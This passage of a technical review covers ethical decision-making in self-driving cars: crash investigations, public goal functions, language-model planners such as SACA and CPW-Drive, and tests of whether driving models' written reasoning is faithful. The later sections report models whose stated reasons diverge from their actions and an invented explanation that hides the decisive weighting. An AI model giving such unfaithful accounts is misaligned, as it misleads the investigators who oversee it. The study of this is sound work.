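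A veto would have helped only if the checker handled uncertainty differently. A checker that classified Herzberg as a stationary object beside the car's path would have approved the plan. One that assumed an unknown object could move like a pedestrian would have slowed the car much earlier, but would also have slowed for some plastic bags. Another option is a checker with its own sensors. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its own software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with this system switched on, the car avoided the collision in 17.

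### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car's rules required it to move out of traffic after a side impact instead of staying where it was. One camera captured the woman's legs, but the software stopped tracking her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

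The rule has a good purpose, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The error was treating the software's best guess about the collision as fact. Suppose that staying put has a penalty of 1 and driving off with a person underneath has a penalty of 1,000. The car should then pull over only if it is more than 99.9% sure that nobody is there. Even if the software were 95% sure of a side impact, the car should stay put. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

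A planner that works with probabilities could apply this reasoning, but only if the perception software's probabilities are well calibrated. If the software had estimated the chance of a person under the car at one in a million, a planner using the formula would also have pulled the car over. Some rules should therefore probably not depend on the software's estimate. For example, after any unexplained impact near where a pedestrian has recently been, the car could stay still until a human had checked the cameras.

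### Goal functions set in public

If rules sometimes have to be broken, someone has to decide when. The Law Commission of England and Wales asked whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, and received views from carmakers, police forces, charities and private individuals. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that most respondents would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it so that an emergency vehicle could pass, about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving, and a minority would never allow it.

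Reed and colleagues, like Goodall, doubt that any list of rules could cover every case. They add that a network can't work out the moral reasons for a decision from examples. They propose that every self-driving car should use an ethical goal function, a formula that scores how good or bad an action is. It resembles Goodall's cost function, but legislators would set it after public consultation. The car would decide whether to mount the pavement by comparing the score for doing so with the score for staying on the road.

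An international body would define the general form of the function, and each country would choose its own values. Governments would first test these values in simulations and then revise them based on how the cars behaved. A car would load new values when it crossed a border. Owners could not change the values, which rules out the ethical knob that some legal scholars have proposed. Manufacturers could make their cars sporty or comfortable within the limits.

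In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), Gros and three colleagues describe a hybrid system built around such a function. Neural networks recognise objects and predict their movements, while a layer of explicit rules and models makes the decision. Developers would be responsible for how accurately the car detects and predicts what happens on the road, and regulators for the car's goals. If a bad goal caused a crash, regulators could correct the goal without retraining the networks.

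Their ethical framework, augmented utilitarianism, scores an action by its outcome, but the score can also depend on who acts, what kind of action it is and how the people affected experience it. Two actions that cause the same injury could therefore score differently if one involved swerving at a bystander. To find out what matters to the public, Gros and colleagues would start with a list of factors that includes physical and psychological harm, moral responsibility and legality. Participants would rank these factors in high-risk and low-risk situations, explain their rankings and suggest any that are missing from the list. Regulators would then check the results against the law.

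This improves on the Moral Machine, which did not let people add considerations of their own. But a goal function needs weights or thresholds as well as a ranking of factors. Neither paper provides weights or thresholds, and neither tests a complete goal function in a car.

Reed and colleagues also overstate their case in saying that a machine can't learn a goal function. Noothigattu and colleagues estimated one from people's votes, and Geisslinger estimated weights from a survey. The stronger argument for leaving the decision to legislators is that fitting the data well doesn't give anyone the authority to impose the result on other road users. A published function would also make it harder for a manufacturer to favour its own customers.

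Reed and colleagues discuss whether the function should apply all the time or only in emergencies. Applying it all the time seems better. An emergency mode needs a reliable way to detect emergencies, which are by definition unusual, and Uber's software detected its emergency far too late. A function that is always active can also slow the car while a danger is still only possible.

### Who decides the hardest cases

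The main objection to hybrids, especially the rules-first design, is that they leave the hardest cases to the neural network, the part people understand least. Committees write rules where they agree. The remaining cases are those that people disagree about or didn't foresee, which also have the fewest training examples. So a manufacturer could truthfully say that its car follows every agreed rule even though a network makes all the controversial decisions.

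The bridge example partly supports this, since the network chooses between the two crashes with the bus. How worrying this is depends on why the rules leave the choice open. If the rules rate two trajectories as about equally good, the network can't do much harm by choosing the wrong one, at least by the standards people have agreed on. But if the rules omit something that matters, one trajectory could be far worse than the other. For example, a rule set that only counts collisions would rate two empty escape routes as equal, even if one led onto a frozen lake.

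A public goal function would narrow the gap because it scores every trajectory. Some of the gap would remain, since the function can also omit the ice and the scores still depend on the networks' perception and predictions. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that adding more explicit knowledge means more work for experts, who have to write, check and maintain it by hand.

A designer could therefore let the network choose between options that the rules rank equally, but not let it decide when no rule applies. In that case the car would brake and stay within its own space, much as Goodall's default and the duty-of-care approach suggest. This would sometimes produce a worse crash than a capable network would have chosen, but people could know the policy in advance, and less of it would be left to the network. It is hard to make the car detect when its rules don't cover a situation, because software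 that has mistaken a frozen lake for a car park will find a rule that seems to apply.

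## Language models that take part in the decision

A car whose rules leave out ice will treat a frozen lake as an empty escape route. A language model, a neural network that is trained on text and can reason and answer in ordinary language, may recognise the danger, because text about winter often mentions cars falling through ice. Designers can also state principles for the model in words, such as "protect people outside the car first, unless they caused the danger", without turning each one into a penalty or a ranking.

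The designer still needs other software to describe the scene to the language model and to turn its answer into steering. A principle written in words also leaves the model to weigh the risks. For example, "Protect people outside the car first" doesn't specify how much extra risk a passenger should bear. An engineer can look that number up in a cost function, but a language model works out the trade-off anew each time and may reach a different answer.

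### SACA: asking the model before the emergency

In *SACA*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that uses a language model to choose an emergency manoeuvre. They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions and answers from more than 50 collision cases that included experts' worked reasoning.

Conventional software first writes a description of the scene, which gives the speed of the car and the position and movement of everything near it. It also includes a guess at what each nearby vehicle is about to do, such as braking or changing lanes, and a risk score for each fixed obstacle. The score comes from

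$$V(x)=\min_{u}\,\max_{\tau}\,h(x_\tau)$$

where $x$ is the car's current state, $u$ is a sequence of steering and braking commands, and $h$ is negative while the car is clear of the obstacle and zero or more once it hits it. For each sequence of commands, the formula takes the worst moment $\tau$, and then it picks the sequence whose worst moment is least bad. If $V$ is still zero or more, the car is in an inevitable collision state with respect to that obstacle. The exact calculation is too slow for a moving car, so a neural network trained on over 31 million recorded samples estimates it, and the software rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

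The language model then chooses one of eight options:

- brake fully;
- swerve left or right;
- swerve left or right while braking;
- drift to a sideways stop, facing left or right;
- do nothing.

A separate controller carries out the manoeuvre. Drifting helps when another vehicle approaches from the side, because it turns the car so that the other vehicle strikes the front or rear, which absorb more energy than the doors. The short list of manoeuvres also prevents the model from commanding steering that the car can't perform.

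A language model takes seconds to answer, so SACA starts early. When the estimated time to collision falls below 5.5 seconds, it follows these steps:

1. It forecasts three versions of the scene as it might look 1.3 seconds before impact.
2. It compares each forecast with a memory of earlier cases. If the similarity is above 90%, it stores the manoeuvre from the earlier case. Between 70% and 90%, it stores the manoeuvre after a rule-based safety check. Below 70%, it asks the language model and stores the answer.
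3. At 1.3 seconds, it compares the real scene with the forecasts. If one is more than 90% similar, the car carries out the stored manoeuvre. Otherwise, a fixed rule makes it brake or swerve.

Afterwards, another language model grades the result and adds the case to the memory.

This procedure applies its safety check only to middling matches. It stores new answers from the language model unchecked, although they need checking most. A veto like the one Pek and Althoff built could fill this gap when a safe plan exists, but not when a crash is unavoidable, because there would be no safe plan to use instead.

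The preview also helps only with dangers that the car can detect 5.5 seconds ahead. When a child runs out between parked vans, or Goodall's bus veers across the bridge at the last moment, SACA falls back on its fixed rule. A car that detects the danger that early can usually just slow down. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), it has 77 metres left and could stop in time by braking at 1.3 m/s², a third of the braking that Pek and Althoff allowed in their tests. Stopping for every vehicle that might cross in five seconds would be intolerable, but the car could at least slow down while the model runs.

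### What the SACA tests measured

Zhao and colleagues tested the system with a full-size electric car. In the first test, the car approached a junction at about 14 m/s. An inflatable car stood across its path, and the software treated it as a truck coming from the left at 7.5 m/s. There was also a pedestrian on the left. According to the model's output, braking might not be enough, the pedestrian ruled out moving left, and there was too little time for an ordinary swerve to the right. The model selected a drift to the right, so that the truck would hit the rear of the electric car.

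The second test used a one-way road with obstacles ahead and another vehicle merging. Here the model chose to brake. The researchers ran each version ten times in each condition, including conditions with no real danger:

| Version | Junction: collision loss | Junction: false-alarm loss | One-way road: collision loss | One-way road: false-alarm loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACA | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0 |
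| Without risk scores and predicted intentions | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Without the extra training | 1.85 | 0.27 | 1.06 | 0.20 |
| Network imitating experts | 2.36 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The collision loss is the energy of the impact multiplied by an injury rate of 0.41 for a crash into the side, 0.35 for the front and 0.21 for the rear. The penalty is 0.5 for an unnecessary brake or swerve and 1 for an unnecessary drift, so SACA's penalty of 0.05 at the junction corresponds to one unnecessary brake or swerve in ten runs.

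On this measure the extra training clearly helped. But Zhao and colleagues argue for language models on the grounds that the models can weigh emotional, legal and ethical factors, and the loss has no term for any of these. The loss is lower when the car is hit gently and from behind. A formula with the same three injury rates could have compared the eight manoeuvres without a language model.

The crash in the junction scenario may also have been avoidable. In the forecast given to the model, the truck's path is 16 metres ahead of the car. On the road surfaces in the test, a car at 14 m/s needs about 11 to 13 metres to stop once the brakes take hold. Whether it would have stopped in time depends on how quickly the brakes take hold and whether the 16 metres are measured from the bumper or the middle of the car.

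Delay is a more serious problem. The system starts at 5.5 seconds and acts at 1.3, so the model has 4.2 seconds to answer. It took 5.7 seconds on average at the junction and 5.3 on the one-way road, with fastest times of 3.7 and 3.5. Zhao and colleagues counted only the runs in which it answered in time, so the table leaves out the slower runs, in which the car would have used the fixed rule. They call the model's speed the main limitation and suggest running it on computers closer to the car.

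The published reasoning for the junction also contains invented figures. The description gives the truck's speed as 7.5 m/s, but the model writes 8.0. It then divides 16 metres by 14 m/s and gets 1.23 seconds instead of 1.14, and in the next line it changes the result to 1.3. These errors probably did not affect the choice, but at 14 m/s the difference between 1.14 and 1.3 seconds is more than two metres. Conventional software would not have made the arithmetic mistake, so it is sensible to have it do all the calculations and pass the results to the model.

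### CPW-Drive: principles with precedents

CPW-Drive states its principles explicitly, whereas SACA's are mostly implicit in its training cases. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes CPW-Drive's principles from 131 Confucian and related classics. A language model extracted keywords from the texts, and the researchers reduced the 40 most frequent to ten principles relevant to driving: wisdom, righteousness, respect, adaptability, benevolence, courage, moderation, propriety, empathy and trustworthiness.

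Principles this general don't determine when a car should change lanes, so Bi and colleagues attached them to precedents. They collected more than 3,000 traffic scenes from a motorway simulator and removed near-duplicates. For each remaining scene, a language model picked the relevant principles, wrote some reasoning and chose an action. People then corrected or discarded the results, which left 135 cases.

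While driving, CPW-Drive finds the three cases most like the current scene and gives the large language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro these cases and a description of the traffic. The model writes its reasoning and picks one of five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

Searching for similar descriptions worked poorly, because the descriptions all follow one template. The search tended to return scenes with the right number of vehicles in the wrong places. Bi and colleagues therefore compare positions. For a vehicle in one scene and a vehicle in another, the similarity is

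$$K = \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta x^2}{4\sigma_x^2}-\frac{\Delta y^2}{4\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences between their positions along and across the road, measured from the self-driving car. With $\sigma_x$ at 5 metres and $\sigma_y$ at about 1.15, a vehicle 10 metres further ahead in the same lane scores 0.37, while one level with it in the next lane scores only 0.10. The program adds up the scores for all pairs and adjusts for the number of vehicles. It does this for the current positions and again for the positions expected one second later, which count for 30% of the total.

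The main measure is the share of 30-second simulated drives without a collision. Each figure below comes from 200 drives.

| Version | Light traffic | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPW-Drive | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |
| Same scenes, no principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Principles listed in the instructions, no cases | 92.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| No cases | 84.0% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Cases without principles, plus an instruction to be cautious | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
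| Best of three earlier systems | 85.0% | 63.5% | 47.0% |

The second row gives the best estimate of what the principles add, 5 to 9 percentage points. Each figure comes from 200 drives, so the gains in light and medium traffic are probably real, but the gain in dense traffic could be chance. Part of the gain could also come from people correcting the Confucian cases more carefully than the plain ones.

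Some of the improvement comes from driving more slowly. CPW-Drive drove at about 84% of the average speed of the surrounding traffic, compared with about 90% for the version without principles. But slowness can't be the whole explanation, because the version told to be cautious was much slower still, at around 60%, and crashed far more often in dense traffic. It avoided changing lanes even when it needed to change.

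The benefit may not come from the Confucian content of the principles, because the comparison was with no principles at all, and ten terms from a driving manual might have worked as well. In the paper's sample decision, the car stays in its lane because the vehicle ahead is 43 metres away and the one in the left lane is only 4 metres ahead. The model's output also describes this choice as reflecting wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence, but the distances alone are enough to justify it. Bi and colleagues also had 40 of the model's answers scored for Confucian values, and the average was 4.4 out of 5. Since the instructions ask for reasoning in Confucian terms, this score mostly confirms that the model followed them.

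CPW-Drive is much too slow for a real car. A decision took 20 seconds on average, and one in twenty took more than 40 seconds. The simulator pauses until the decision is made, but a real car travelling at the speed in the sample scene would cover about 435 metres in 20 seconds. The tests also contained no dilemmas. Each drive ended at the first collision, and all collisions counted the same. The results therefore concern safe control on a simulated motorway, where even the best version crashed in 28% of half-minute drives in dense traffic.

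### Driving models that reason in text

SACA and CPW-Drive give a general language model a written description of the road. A vision-language-action model is a single network that works directly from camera images and produces both a line of reasoning and a trajectory. The chipmaker NVIDIA has released a family of such models called Alpamayo.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the method. Its training data pair recorded driving with short explanations that link each decision to its causes, for example that the car slows down because a cyclist is moving out. Software wrote many of these explanations, with people involved. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for trajectories that matched its stated reasons.

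*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the explanation and the trajectory are connected. The language part takes in the images, the car's recent movement and an instruction, and writes the explanation word by word. A second part, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a series of accelerations and curves, which become the trajectory. At each step it uses the language part's internal state, which covers the images and the explanation, so the written reasons can influence the trajectory but need not determine it.

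Designs now use large models for development and small ones in the car. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 1, which has about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), as a teacher for smaller models. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, the best of its six predicted trajectories was on average 0.91 metres from the comparison path over 6.4 seconds of difficult driving. In simulation, where the model's actions change what happens next, it had collisions and near misses that did not show up in this comparison.

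NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presented the newest version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, in November. It has 2 billion parameters, is small enough to run on a car's own computer, and writes out its reasoning only when the situation requires it. Practice in a simulator improved its driving score there by 48.9%. According to the page's summary, which is also AI-generated, the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a trajectory. A car at 14 m/s travels less than 3 metres in that time.

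This is about thirty times faster than SACA and fast enough for many emergencies. But an average over routine driving would understate the delay in an emergency, because the model often writes nothing when the driving is routine. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) treats the reasoning as the main bottleneck in the first version, followed by trajectory refinement.

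None of these results separates crashes that the car could not avoid, if there were any, from collisions that better driving would have prevented. The explanations record why a car slowed down or changed lanes, but they contain no ethical principle. A model trained on them could therefore learn to slow down for a cyclist without learning whom to put at risk when slowing down is not enough.

It is also unclear how much a language model's broad knowledge helps. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only network drove better than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator, although it had 68 million parameters, about 1/150 as many as Alpamayo 1, and trained in less than a day on eight graphics processors. This claim comes from the network's developers, and a simulator may contain few of the strange situations in which broad knowledge would matter. *CausalDriveBench*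 (2026) tests part of that knowledge more directly. It asks models, including Alpamayo 1.5, which visible objects are affecting the car's driving and which are not, and measures how well their trajectories respond when the scene changes.

### What language models choose in crash dilemmas

Since neither group of driving systems faced a real dilemma, the evidence on what language models would choose comes from questionnaires.

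In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of language models with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, including GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Most answered 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas, while those that reason at length before answering answered 5,000.

For each of the nine factors in the original experiment, Takemoto calculated how much it changed a model's choices. If a model spares a character 70% of the time when she is young and 40% when she is old, the effect of age is 0.3. The distance between a model and the public is then

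$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

where $m_k$ is the effect of factor $k$ on the model and $h_k$ its effect on the human visitors. Larger models were closer to the public, with $D$ roughly proportional to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer. Halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger, which is most of the range in the study. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. For the commercial models, the sizes were outside estimates.

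Models that reason at length were also closer to the public's judgments, especially among small models. By the study's coefficients, they were about 30% closer at 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion. This is encouraging because a model has to be small to fit in a car, but a car has little time for lengthy reasoning before a crash. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, though nearly all were released within two years of each other.

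The distance only measures agreement with the people who visited a website, most of them from Western countries, though Takemoto sometimes calls a smaller distance better moral judgement. Suppose these visitors are 30 percentage points more likely to spare a character of high status than one of low status. A model that copies all their preferences has a distance of zero. A model that ignores status, as German and EU rules require of a car, but agrees with them on the other eight factors scores worse, with a distance of 0.3.

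Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to choose a model's values instead of measuring them. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by cheating. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version learned to maximise

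$$u=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $\pi(x,\hat y)$ is its payoff if it plays $x$ and the other player does what it expects, and $\pi(x,x)$ is its payoff if the other player does the same as it does. The weight $\kappa$ was 0.5. Suppose cooperating earns 81 each, cheating earns 38 each, and a cooperator with a cheating partner gets 34. Expecting the other player to cheat, the rational version also cheats, because 38 beats 34. For the moral version, cooperating is worth the average of 34 and 81, or 57.5, so it cooperates.

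Lu and colleagues then asked the models questions from Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys about self-driving cars. All three models, including the unmodified GPT-4o, answered in every one of 200 sessions that it was moral to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. About three-quarters of the human participants had agreed. The models differed more when asked how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale from 0 to 100:

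| Respondent | Car that saves most lives, relative aboard | Same car, colleague aboard | Car that protects passengers, relative aboard | Same car, colleague aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| Rational version | 20 | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral version | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |
| People | 27 | 37 | 46 | 41 |

The moral version treats relatives and colleagues alike, as its training would suggest. Lu and colleagues consider the rational version's answers consistent with self-interest, since its rating of the life-saving car drops sharply when a relative is on board. But a self-interested buyer with a relative on board should want the protective car, which the rational version rated at 0.

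The study shows that a few hundred examples about a game can change a model's answers about cars. This could help someone set a model's values, but a manufacturer that retrains a model for another purpose could also change the model's crash preferences and not notice unless it checks them again.

### The same question in different words

The rational version's average score was 20, but its answers varied widely. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was 40.1. This is the largest value possible for 200 answers with that average, and it means every answer was either 0 or 100. Given the same question each time, the model answered 100 (certain to buy the car) in 40 sessions and 0 (certain not to) in 160. A manufacturer can remove this kind of variation by making the model always give its most probable answer, but a small change in the question might still change that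 answer.

Small changes to a scenario can greatly change a language model's answers. In 11% of sessions where GPT-4o took the role of the passenger, it expected self-driving cars to protect the passenger. This rose to 49% when the passenger was somebody else. The models often refused to answer until Lu and colleagues told them that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nobody would be harmed. In a car, that statement would be false, and if the model refused to answer, the car would use whatever default its engineers had provided.

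The wording of instructions affects driving as well as opinions. In the CPW-Drive tests, listing the ten principles in the instructions, without any cases, prevented nearly as many crashes as the full system. The choice of model also affects driving. When Zhao and colleagues gave three models the same emergency and the same instructions, xAI's Grok swerved left while braking, the unmodified OpenAI model drifted, and their own version swerved right while braking.

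There is less evidence on how changing the language of the prompt affects a model's answers. Takemoto gave every model identical prompts. He expects other prompts to change the size of the effect but not its direction, and calls for comparisons across cultures. A carmaker that sells in many countries would need to test whether its own model gives the same answer when its instructions are in Polish as when they are in Portuguese.

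### Doing the reasoning in advance

Delay, instability and invented facts are much easier to deal with when no crash is imminent. A manufacturer could have a large language model apply written principles to thousands of simulated crashes, ask it each question several times in different words, and have people review the cases where its answers differ. The manufacturer could then train a small, fast network on the checked answers. This is close to Goodall's second phase, with the language model doing much of the scoring and people correcting it. Bi and colleagues built their 135 cases in a similar way, and NVIDIA already uses large models to train small ones.

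The drawback is that the car then lacks a language model's broad knowledge in a situation that nobody simulated. A slow model on board could still supply some of it, because many relevant facts, such as a lake being frozen or a marathon being under way, don't change from one second to the next. A model that takes five seconds to recognise a race from its barriers and banners could warn the planner that people might step into the road, well before Kauppinen's misdirected runners jump over the barrier.

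A designer could then let the model's advice make the car more careful but never less. A mistake by the model would usually only delay the car, and the planner would never have to wait for an answer. Even so, advice to be careful can carry risks. In the CPW-Drive tests in dense traffic, the model crashed in 45% of drives when instructed to be cautious and in 33% without that instruction.

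## Explaining a crash decision in plain language

Any part of a self-driving car's software can fail, including a language model that advises it, and after a crash someone has to find out which part failed. Goodall's third phase therefore requires explanations in natural language.

An explanation serves this purpose only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the decision. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. After the Cruise crash, "the car pulled over because something hit its side" would have been wrong about the impact but faithful, and it would have led engineers to the fault.

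### One swerve, two explanations

In an invented crash, a self-driving car with one occupant is driving beside a cycle lane on its right when another car cuts in front of it and stops dead. The self-driving car can brake in its lane and hit the other car, or swerve into the cycle lane, where a cyclist is riding straight ahead. It swerves and knocks him down. Its planner adds up everyone's risk, and the log contains these figures:

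| | Brake in lane | Swerve right |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's occupant | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Risk to the other driver | 0.04 | 0 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Weight on the occupant's risk | 2 | 2 |
| **Total cost** | **0.28** | **0.24** |

A short program could turn the log into sentences:

> The car swerved because swerving had a lower risk score (0.24) than braking (0.28). It estimated a 40% chance of hitting the cyclist, and it counted the risk to its own occupant twice. If it had counted everyone equally, braking would have scored 0.16 and swerving 0.22, and the car would have braked.

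A language model that had only the video and the car's path might write this instead:

> A car cut in and stopped suddenly, leaving no room to brake. To avoid a serious collision, the self-driving car moved into the cycle lane, which appeared clear. The cyclist then moved into its path.

The second explanation is misleading, although many people would find it easier to follow and the video would confirm its first sentence. The planner had tracked the cyclist all along and selected an action with a 40% chance of hitting him. The explanation also omits the doubled weight, which decided the outcome, because a video can't show it. An engineer who believed this explanation would try to predict cyclists' movements better and leave the weight unchanged.

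The first explanation is limited too, because it covers only the planner's last step and doesn't explain why a neural network put the chance of a collision at 40%. It also needs a planner that assigns explicit penalties, which a car that drives with a single network may not have.

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, obtained partial explanations from such a network by adding a check outside it. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, recorded facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the vehicle ahead. Five fixed rules then removed any of the network's 32 candidate paths that conflicted with these facts, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light or passing within half a metre of another road user. Whenever this changed the car's path, the software could report the rule and the fact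 responsible.

On a set of difficult simulated scenes, the check changed the path in 1,221 of 5,912 frames. The stated fact matched the simulator's data in only 40% of these changes. The recorded reasons were the real reasons for the changes even when the facts were wrong, so a reviewer could find the errors by comparing the fact sheet with the map. But a danger missing from the fact sheet leaves no record, and the model missed about a third of the red lights in real images. The check also doesn't explain why the network chose one of the remaining paths over another.

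### Extracting rules from a network

To extract readable rules from a network, as Goodall suggested, engineers commonly give it thousands of situations, record its decisions, and fit a decision tree to the results. One branch might be "if the next lane is empty, swerve; otherwise, if a cyclist is within two metres, brake". The tree's fidelity is the share of situations in which it makes the same decision as the network.

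Goodall warned that rules do not represent every decision accurately and that some are too complex to be useful. A high average fidelity can hide the first problem. Suppose the test set has 100,000 situations, of which 300 are emergencies. A tree with 99.5% fidelity disagrees with the network 500 times, and those 500 could include all 300 emergencies. Fidelity therefore has to be measured separately on emergencies, which means simulating many of them.

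Even an accurate tree describes what the network usually does and may be wrong about a particular crash. Investigators can explain that crash more accurately by fitting a small tree to the network's decisions in hundreds of slight variations on it. This would show which changes affected the decision in very similar crashes, though the same changes might not matter in others.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

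A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different decision. For the swerve, it might be "had the cyclist been half a metre further left, the car would have braked". If that position raised the chance of hitting him to 60%, swerving would score 0.34, which is worse than the score for braking. Investigators can test this without understanding the software, by moving the cyclist in the recorded scene and running the software again.

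Several such explanations can be true at once. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025), which concerns planning software in general, considers changes to the starting situation, the available actions and the goals. In the example, the cyclist could be in a different position, the brakes could be stronger, or the program could give everyone equal weight. The first change draws attention to the cyclist, the second to the brakes and the third to the programmer's choice. A manufacturer that published only the first would be telling the truth but misleading people about what needed to change. Investigators should therefore choose for themselves which changes to test.

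Replanning can also measure how much each road user affected the car. The method in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) plans a trajectory for an empty road, then another with a single road user added, and compares the two. Other methods start with the full scene and remove one road user at a time. These can fail when two pedestrians cross together, because the car would still stop if either one were removed, so neither would appear to matter. Adding each pedestrian on its own to an empty road shows that both matter. But this method would miss the effect of two parked vans that the car could pass separately, if together they leave too narrow a gap.

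A language model can run such tests and write up the results. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model uses a driving simulator to check what would have happened if, say, another vehicle had gone straight on. The evaluation covered ten scenarios with up to five vehicles, and three scenarios included vehicles hidden from view. Depending on the language model, the simulations improved the perceived correctness of the explanations by 7.67% to 17.83%.

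What-if answers are much weaker evidence when nobody reruns the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) prompts a model to look at an accident video and write the cause of the accident, a what-if question and an answer, each in 10 to 20 words. The results may be useful for training, but the answers are guesses and would not show what a particular car's software would have done.

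### Explanations written by a network

In 2018, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues tried to link an explanation to the network that controlled the car. Their controller network predicted the car's acceleration and change of course from video, and mapped the parts of the image it gave most weight to. A second network described what the car was doing and gave a reason, for example that it was slowing down because the light was red. The researchers trained the second network to give weight to the same parts of the image as the controller.

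This makes it less likely that the explanation mentions something the controller ignored. However, two networks can focus on the same cyclist for different reasons. The wording also came from BDD-X, a dataset in which people watched recordings of other people's drives and wrote down what the driver did and why, so the network learned to write an observer's explanation.

More recent datasets have the same weakness. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built about 50,000 examples by giving GPT-4.1 a description of each scene and the trajectory the human driver then took, and asking it to explain the driver's logic. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 explanations and had only two redone. They could judge whether an explanation made sense, but not whether it was the driver's real reason.

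Song and colleagues then trained driving models with and without these explanations. Leaving them out hardly changed the planning scores, while leaving out the car's own movements and route caused large drops. A model trained without explanations or camera images did at least as well as one that had both. A car's speed and recent path are often enough to predict what it will do next, so a model can score well and write sensible reasons without basing its driving on them. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, also warns that a planner may choose a safe trajectory and give a misleading explanation for it.

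### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

If a factor helped cause a decision, changing it should sometimes change the decision. Song and colleagues compared models they had trained differently, which doesn't show whether a trained model uses the reasons it writes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with four models that write their reasoning before they output a trajectory.

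The researchers let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a trajectory from the edited text and the original images. One edit, for example, replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also tested paraphrases with the same meaning and subtracted their effect. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked out the camera images.

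The table gives the results for three of the models on NVIDIA's driving recordings. The first two columns of figures show how far the car's trajectory moved on average, as a share of how far blanking the cameras moved it. The last column shows how often the trajectory ended on the side stated in the unedited reasoning.

| Model | Different decision written in | All reasoning deleted | Stated left or right matched the path |
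|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's written reasoning usually gives the correct direction of travel but has little influence on the path. Replacing the decision in the text with a different one changed the path less than removing the text. The reasoning is therefore more useful as a forecast of the path than as an explanation of it. With Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the text does change the path, but the model's own text was wrong about left and right more often than right.

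Some of that second result may come from how Manalu and colleagues measured direction. They checked only which side the path ended on, so if a car nudges half a metre to the left on a road that bends right, the statement "nudge left" counts as wrong. On another dataset, AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended seven metres apart. This suggests that many of its statements were about full turns, which are much easier to match.

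For Alpamayo 1.5, 19% means that the path moved by an extra 0.64 metres on average and 2 metres at its end, enough to determine whether the car hits a cyclist. A model also should not follow its text completely. If the edited text describes a clear road but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop. A weak response to edited text may therefore be partly desirable.

Changing the scene avoids this conflict between text and images. Manalu and colleagues erased the object cited in a model's reasoning, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but it did not always match the trajectory. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's stated manoeuvre switched from a nudge right to a nudge left, but its path hardly changed.

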